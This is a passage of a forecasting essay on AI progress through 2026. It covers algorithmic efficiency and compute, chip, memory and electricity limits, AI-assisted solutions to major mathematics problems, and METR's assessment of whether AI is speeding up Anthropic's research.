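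Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve with more test-time compute only up to the largest amount they used on any one task in training from models that keep improving well beyond it. He thinks the second kind of scaling is newer and that laboratories are still learning how to get more of it. If he is right, a company that wants one very difficult answer can buy more compute to get abilities that would otherwise have to wait for another model.

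The timing suggests that these uses of compute matter a lot. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to rise faster in the same few months that companies scaled up reinforcement learning, used more compute to answer questions and introduced reasoning models. The only metric that showed no acceleration was from WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Because companies made these changes at about the same time, it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

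Ord's 2025 forecast looks too pessimistic about the pace of AI progress, which has sped up since he made it. It looks more accurate about compute, because much of the progress since then seems to have come from better methods.

### How fast methods improve

To measure algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed

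capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate has three steps:

1. Within a family of models that Meta trained by the same recipe, b is constant, so the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute gives k. The average over three Llama families was 0.168.
2. With k known, they calculated b for each leading model. It rose by 0.297 a year.
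3. To offset a rise of 0.297, compute can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

The central estimate is sixfold a year, but the range runs from 1 to 50. The uncertainty comes mostly from k. One Llama family gives four and another gives 20, and the researchers could not find out why. They also estimate that capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held fixed, better methods would have added around 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half the total.

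The equation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption fails for the most important change of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of them had increased efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together had increased it 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so even the small gains overlapped.

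Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, at a range of scales. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage grows. If two methods are equally good at compute C₀ and the newer one's exponent is r times as large, then the older one needs (C/C₀)^(r−1) times as much compute to match the newer one at compute C. With r = 1.3, chosen only for illustration, the factor is 2 at ten times C₀ and 63 at a million times C₀. Extrapolating from their small models, they estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of about 350. The switch and the better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured in logarithms.

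This partly contradicts Ord, who wrote that better methods reduce the compute needed by a constant factor and leave the scaling unchanged. His description fits most of the changes the team tested, but the transformer changed the exponent. As with 3-SAT, this sort of improvement makes additional computing power more valuable.

It also means that the contributions of hardware and methods are hard to separate. A researcher with a small computer in 2017 might have seen little reason to prefer a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the comparison. A series of ever-larger models with the same modern design, and no new inventions, appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

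In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the effect but thinks it distorts companies' own estimates very little, because the companies probably compare each method with one from a few months before, at nearly the same scale, rather than with a ten-year-old design. He had no company data to confirm this and asks the companies to publish it.

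### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

According to Kaplan's post, Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. For Anthropic, this contradicts the general assumption among outsiders that the best models of 2026 took far more compute than those of 2023. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the post.

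Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year when Ord wrote about it. At that pace, training a leading model would have taken about 2.6 × 10^27 operations by the autumn of 2026, more than 25 times the upper limit for most of these Claude models. Kaplan concludes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms, and that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss is.

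Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest, such as Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOPs, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* also reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical. Still, the statement is direct evidence from a leading company, and it supports the same conclusion as the drop in Anthropic's loss from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026.

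The disclosure matters in practice because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25. Kaplan thinks it may be possible to stay at the frontier for some time without exceeding 10^26 in one training run.

None of this makes compute unimportant. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, for generating training text and for reinforcement learning. The final run is only part of the bill. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

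(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute for experiments then speeds up progress by 37%, even with the same staff. The exponents are assumed, not measured, but they show why one cannot assume algorithmic progress would stay at sixfold a year if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### The supply of chips and money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

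By January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. According to another Epoch AI series, the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster than sales, doubling every seven months since August 2024 and reaching 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that, a data centre of this size could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten days. At least one company could therefore have done much larger runs than Anthropic's in 2026 without waiting for faster chips.

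Most of the growth comes from spending. The performance of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months and their cost every 13 months, according to 2025 figures from Epoch AI. Performance was growing about 2.5-fold a year and cost about 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar was growing only 1.33-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every 29 months.

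Spending cannot keep growing like that for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course to invest more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or earn more from AI. If costs grew 1.9-fold a year for 15 years, they would rise about 15,000-fold, and a $100 million training run would become a $1.5 trillion one.

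### Memory and electricity

A chip can also sit idle because data does not reach it in time. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the parameters that the model uses. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reading 67 billion bytes of parameters takes 20 milliseconds. It could perform 20 trillion operations in that time, but the token needs only about 130 billion, less than 1% of that number. Companies reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces many tokens. Long chains of thought make it harder to serve many users at once, because the chip also has to store and reread data about each user's earlier tokens. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and new factories take years to build.

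Electricity is the other bottleneck outside the chip. By July 2026, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. A large data centre can take a year or two to build, but a new high-capacity grid connection often takes longer, so some operators have installed their own gas turbines. Slow grid connections delay particular sites but don't set a firm limit on total AI computing.

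Over a longer period, electricity supply limits the growth of AI computing capacity. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year, so if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, power use grows about 1.8-fold. Starting from 20 gigawatts, AI would need all of the world's present electricity output, an average of about 3,500 gigawatts, in about nine years. By then, capacity would be a few thousand times larger, still far less than a million times.

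### How efficient chips can become

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 draws 700 watts, which works out to 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

Engineers cannot recover most of that factor with ordinary chips. One arithmetic operation erases many bits, transistors need more than the minimum energy to work reliably, and much of the energy goes into charging the wires that carry data. Taking all this into account, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that current types of silicon chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the best ones then available. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit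 before 2040.

Part of the recent improvement came from chip designers moving from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits. Each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform, but few halvings remain. omid-sar's *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* summarises the computer scientist Tim Dettmers's argument that when hardware stops improving quickly, costs will start to rise steeply for ever smaller gains. Computers that avoid erasing bits, or that use light instead of electric current, might escape some of these limits, but nobody has built one that can train a leading model.

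### How long a millionfold increase would take

If something grows by a factor of g each year, a millionfold increase takes log(10^6)/log(g) years. Researchers often multiply growth in compute by algorithmic progress to get growth in *effective compute*, the compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one's performance.

| What grows | Growth a year | Years to a millionfold increase |
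|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, with a fixed budget | 1.33 | 49 |
| New chip capacity | 2.5 | 15 |
| Methods, central estimate | 6 | 8 |
| Chips and methods, central estimate | 15 | 5 |
| Chips and methods, highest estimate | 125 | 3 |

At the lowest estimate, methods add nothing and the answer is again 15 years. The five-year figure is at least consistent with past progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a millionfold increase in effective compute adds 0.168 × ln(10^6), or 2.3 units of capability, about four times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, that gain takes a little over four years.

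The calculation treats chip sales as the compute of one training run, but companies divide their chips among answering users, experiments and training, and can change the shares quickly. All the chips in the world in January 2026, running together for three months at 40% of their peak, could have performed almost 5 × 10^28 operations. That is nearly 500 times Anthropic's 10^26, so a single run could become far larger without any growth in sales. Runs could also stay the same size for years while sales grew rapidly, as seems to have happened with many of the Claude models.

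It also assumes that the growth rates are steady and independent. Fifteen years of 2.5-fold annual growth would exceed the limits on money and electricity. Five years would multiply capacity by about 100, which is expensive but more plausible. Progress in methods might slow if growth in compute does, for the reasons Gundlach and Tadepalli give, or speed up if AI systems find more methods. The sixfold annual rate is an estimate for benchmark scores up to 2025, which include gains from longer reasoning that don't appear in the loss. A millionfold increase in effective compute therefore might not halve the loss, even if the 2020 law were exactly right.

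If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, even a fifteenfold increase every year produces only steady progress. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate rises, but for chips it has fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale halved the contribution that new hardware could make each year. The faster rise in capabilities since 2024 must therefore have come mainly from better methods, or from companies using more of their compute for practice and to produce answers.

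## Mathematics since 2024: the pace after AI's first successes

Mathematics gives the clearest record of what models have gained from extra training and longer thinking, because each result has a date and computers can check many of them.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad |
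| January 2026 | Erdős problem 728, a minor open question about divisibility |
| May 2026 | The unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem from 1946 |
| August 2026 | Ten open problems in one release |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem |
| October 2026 | 372 groups of results on open problems; the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis; a stronger Navier–Stokes result |

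### From contest problems to open ones

DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold standard with proofs in ordinary language. The mix of problems on the exam accounts for part of that improvement. Grant Sanderson told Patel that DeepMind would have won gold in 2024 if the exam had contained less combinatorics and more geometry, which its system solved almost instantly.

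Research problems came next. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester had collected on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving them to GPT-5.2 in batches. They announced their first solution on Christmas Day 2025, but within hours somebody pointed out that Erdős had published one in 1977. On 4 January they solved problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

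The next few months looked like the stall that the first-step fallacy would predict. In February, eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof, with ten unpublished problems from their own research. Public models produced confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In March the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, but that AI had then stopped solving them on its own. At least three groups had run the best models on every remaining problem and found little.

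The stall ended on 20 May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős expected that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane would grow barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon sharpened the result to about n^1.014 pairs. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems from across mathematics and computer science.

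### Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It is easy to write down a flow that does this and work out the force it would need, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In September OpenAI's agents found a shrinking, stretching vortex in which the enormous terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved, with heavy use of AI, that a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time with no outside force.

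On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from one unreleased model, in 372 groups. Some groups solve a problem and others make partial progress. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Later that month OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in a report by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on.

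The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, except those at the negative even numbers. If no zero has a real part above θ, the count of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^θ.

Until October nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One of OpenAI's manuscripts lowered the limit to 7/8, and on 20 November Alpöge published a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, that lowers it to 1/2. For *x* = 10^24, these limits give errors of about 10^21 and 10^12, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first result covered a quarter of the distance from 1 to 1/2. The complete proof followed 45 days later and does not seem to have built on the first. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating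 says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that the October proof combined many familiar ideas, while the November one looks completely different at first glance.

### A list drawn up in advance

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, so it could not have selected them to make AI look good. People solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 26 years. Between September and November 2026, AI systems and the mathematicians working with them solved two more and half of another. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the other half of the Yang–Mills problem are still open. That remaining half is to prove that there is a *mass gap*, a minimum energy above that of empty space.

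Bergal's survey of older conjectures found that about 0.6% of those still open were resolved each year. At that rate, one of six open problems should be resolved about every 28 years, which fits the period up to 2026 well. The number of cases is tiny, and companies targeted these problems because they were famous, but such a burst of solutions is still hard to explain as luck.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, professional-level forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

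### FrontierMath and the effect of a ceiling

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% when that level launched in July 2025. That autumn, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs and that five of them were among the 20 OpenAI could not see, so OpenAI's access does not explain the score.

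In May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% by the end of the year. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

A test with a ceiling can exaggerate acceleration. If most of its problems are about equally hard, the score stays near zero while models improve, then shoots up once they are good enough for the typical problem. One common correction uses the odds, meaning the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, and treats each doubling of the odds as an equal improvement. Both measures are easy to calculate here:

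| Period | Points gained per month | Growth in the odds per month |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | 2.7 | 42% |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 7.7 | 66% |

The pace almost tripled in points but rose by only about half in log-odds, and the log-odds figure depends on a couple of answers. If GPT-5 Pro had scored eight, its combined total over the two runs, the log-odds pace would have risen by less than a tenth.

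The ceiling also makes further progress hard to measure, because even a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could score at most 2.4 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model thousands of open problems partly because its existing mathematics tests had saturated. Open problems have no such ceiling, but nobody knows in advance how hard each one is, so the number solved is not a consistent measure of progress either.

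### What the computing power did

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in some detail:

1. On 1 September researchers gave groups of AI agents different versions of each open Millennium problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down.
2. About 100 agents solved an easier relative, the Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours. These are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.
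3. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.

The successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. If they all worked throughout, they used about 100 years of agent time, some 176 times as much as the Euler problem took. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

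Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars". That fits a rough estimate based on GPT-6 Astra, which costs $50 per million output tokens according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At that price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. The model used in the run was more capable than Astra and might cost more.

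Most of the other results cost far less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* values the tokens used for the ten August solutions at roughly $2,000. The average October result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt.

A large amount of computing power probably helped with Navier–Stokes, but it does not explain all of the year's progress. In the spring, repeated sweeps with the existing models produced almost nothing new. Tao compared those models to machines in a dark mountain range that can jump two metres, so they clear every low wall and then stop until somebody builds a better machine. Better models arrived in May, August and September. OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version during the Navier–Stokes run, so nobody outside the company can separate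 the effect of the newer model from the effect of running 10,000 copies.

Part of the obstacle was that people had not asked the models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, after OpenAI announced the August results, users got two older models to prove one of them, the existence of "non-sofic" groups, in an ordinary chat window. A burst of solutions can therefore include some that older models could have found months earlier.

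### Guided search and machine checking

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours could not have produced the paper by brute force. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10 billion possible sequences of two tokens and 10^15 of three. The whole run produced too little text to list every three-token sequence, and the paper is 166 pages long.

The model makes the search possible by giving high probability to steps that a mathematician might consider sensible, much as AlphaGo's policy network did with moves. A checker then removes the steps that are wrong. Take the statement that the square of an even number is even:

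- The model proposes writing the number as 2k. Lean accepts this and reports what is left to prove, that (2k)² is even.
- The model proposes (2k)² = 2k². Lean rejects the step, because the equation is false for most k.
- The model tries (2k)² = 2 × (2k²). Lean accepts it, and the proof is complete.

A proof checker can reject a wrong proof in a fraction of a second without human attention, so even an unreliable prover is useful. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find that proof among roughly 297 wrong ones that look convincing.

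Formal verification can come at the end instead of at every step. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents first found a proof, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Patel doubts that Lean has mattered much to the progress so far, since the model's published reasoning on the unit distance problem contained no Lean. Sanderson partly agrees, but thinks Lean could let a system explore mathematics for years without anyone checking in.

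Lean was essential to the Riemann proof, which runs to 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Independent groups confirmed the proof within a day. They also had to check that the formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, because Lean will also certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

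### How much was new

The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes matters here because an AI run that starts with the key idea is a much weaker test of discovery. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had actually solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an external force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method the pair were using. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

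The proofs differ considerably, and OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, so copying seems unlikely. The rumour may still have helped by suggesting that the problem could now be solved. Barreto and Price had similarly noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. In its October prompts, OpenAI told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

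Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogue of the hypothesis, but Stepanov's relied on something like differentiation, which whole numbers lack. Claude proposed the substitute, a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, and was well ahead of Alpöge by the end.

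### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematics is easy to check and easy to repeat, because a problem stays the same however often a model attempts it. Patel calls the second property "grindability". A program can easily tell whether an online order has gone through, but a company cannot practise the same checkout on a live shop a thousand times at once, because the shop will block it. Most business decisions are hard to score and cannot be replayed.

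Even within mathematics, only some achievements are quick to check. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the right way to think about solving polynomial equations. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula exists for equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then developed the idea of symmetry much further, but journals and academies rejected his work. Others took about forty years to turn it into group theory, which physicists used in the twentieth century to predict quarks. A scoring rule that rewarded solved problems would have given Galois almost no credit, although it would have rewarded Abel's proof.

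More than two dozen Fields Medalists, including Tao, made a related objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter from September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding, for which a solution is only a proxy. Using open problems as a benchmark might close off lines of work before they produce new techniques or questions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On this view, theorems are being proved faster, but nobody has measured whether understanding is also growing faster.

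Reports of successes also leave out most of the failures. Tao said in March that systematic studies found a success rate of only 1% or 2% per problem. Three large efforts have published how many problems they tried:

| Published | Problems tried | Newly solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, team led by DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May 2026, DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| October 2026, OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | about 9% |

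The rise is large, but the problems were different each time. OpenAI's groups include partial results. The company left out results it considered minor and did not say which problems its model failed to solve. Failed attempts also raise the cost of each success. If each of DeepMind's 353 attempts in May cost $300, each success cost almost $12,000.

A third reason for caution is that AI may be using up a stock of known results that had not yet been connected. Tao said that almost all of the first 50 Erdős problems had attracted hardly any published work, and that the typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Sanderson calls such links lightning bolts between fields and contrasts them with building new theory, which mathematicians had to do before they could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If most of the 2026 results are links of this kind, progress could slow once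 models have made the available connections, and nobody knows how many there are. Tao thinks that existing methods typically handle 80% of the problem in a top-journal paper and that the rest needs a new idea.

### The case that other fields will follow

The opposite view is that other fields will follow mathematics. Most of this progress came from models that were not specialised theorem provers. TensorFeed points out that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general-purpose reasoning model with no search tools built for the problem. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's Sebastian Bubeck argues that the training methods are general too. He argues that a system that can sustain a long proof has learned to find and fix its own errors, which every science requires.

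Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Five years later, models were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. The weaknesses people pointed out at each stage were usually real, but the next model usually overcame them.

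Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Like Patel, he includes AI research. The evidence since the summer fits this version best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near-perfect scores on a test of exploiting software flaws and on a set of interactive puzzles, both of which a program can mark. But a benchmark has to be easy to mark, so high scores on many benchmarks are little evidence of how well AI does work that is hard to mark.

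The Riemann proof may provide better evidence. Before it appeared, Sanderson said that a proof by lightning bolt would have little bearing on ordinary office work. But he said an AI that could build the right new theory would be so capable that he would be surprised if the effects stayed within mathematics. Keating's first impression suggests new theory, while Alpöge's account suggests a bold extension of older ideas. Mathematicians should be able to tell which it is once they have turned the 17 million lines into a readable argument.

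## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts depend more on AI research than on any other field that might follow mathematics, because if AI speeds up AI research, the better models that result may speed it up again. Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about AI's effect on AI research beyond what companies chose to publish. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October, and published its assessment on 5 November.

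### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. The main result is that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also described this as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

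Overall, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, a wider range than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The answer depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April, and an otherwise steady rate of progress. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

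METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Steady growth in compute, which may well have continued, can't easily explain a change of pace. METR's best guess was that using AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

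The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI and the acceleration may have other causes. METR itself thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's jump on the index, notes that Anthropic credited those advances to research done without significant help from AI. Tadepalli argues that growth in the compute Anthropic uses for research, as opposed to the final training runs, explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation.

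Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had good reason to be wary, because in its own trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, but so many programmers now refuse to work without AI that METR can no longer run the trial properly.

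The public can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster too.

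Even with nothing removed, the index would have two weaknesses. It consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like an acceleration. On the other hand, METR's summary lists signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and cases in which the models' real-world effects grew faster than the index.

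Most of AI's help came from people using models as assistants, and METR did not find that AI was doing the research by itself. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* cites METR's report as saying that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

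### Do other measures show the same bend?

| Measure | Recent pace | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | – | 1.9 times its rate before October 2025 |
| Epoch AI's index | 14 points a year since late 2024 | About twice its rate before early 2024 |
| OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure |
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.5 months or so | About twice its earlier rate |

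OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, but on this index the company's recent pace is only about 17% above the trend since late 2024, much less than Anthropic's near doubling. The OpenAI figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site iXBT of OpenAI's November report on research acceleration.

The speedups also happened at different times. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and before AI could do much useful research. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, some months after OpenAI, so its baseline may have been low and part of its later speedup could be catching up.

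The indices also contain different tests. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's and Epoch AI's give different results. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while differences between the top models on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because a feedback loop in AI research first needs agents that write code. That is a reasonable choice for that purpose, but Anthropic's index is also the one on which a company that specialises in coding agents will appear to progress fastest.

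METR's time horizon has the opposite problem, because models are becoming too capable for its tasks to measure. In April 2026, the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every three to four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). At that pace, the time horizon would have grown from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 70 hours by November. To confirm this, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person a week or more.

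There is good evidence that AI progress is faster than it was in 2023. The evidence for a second acceleration, since October 2025, comes mainly from one company.

### The bottleneck argument

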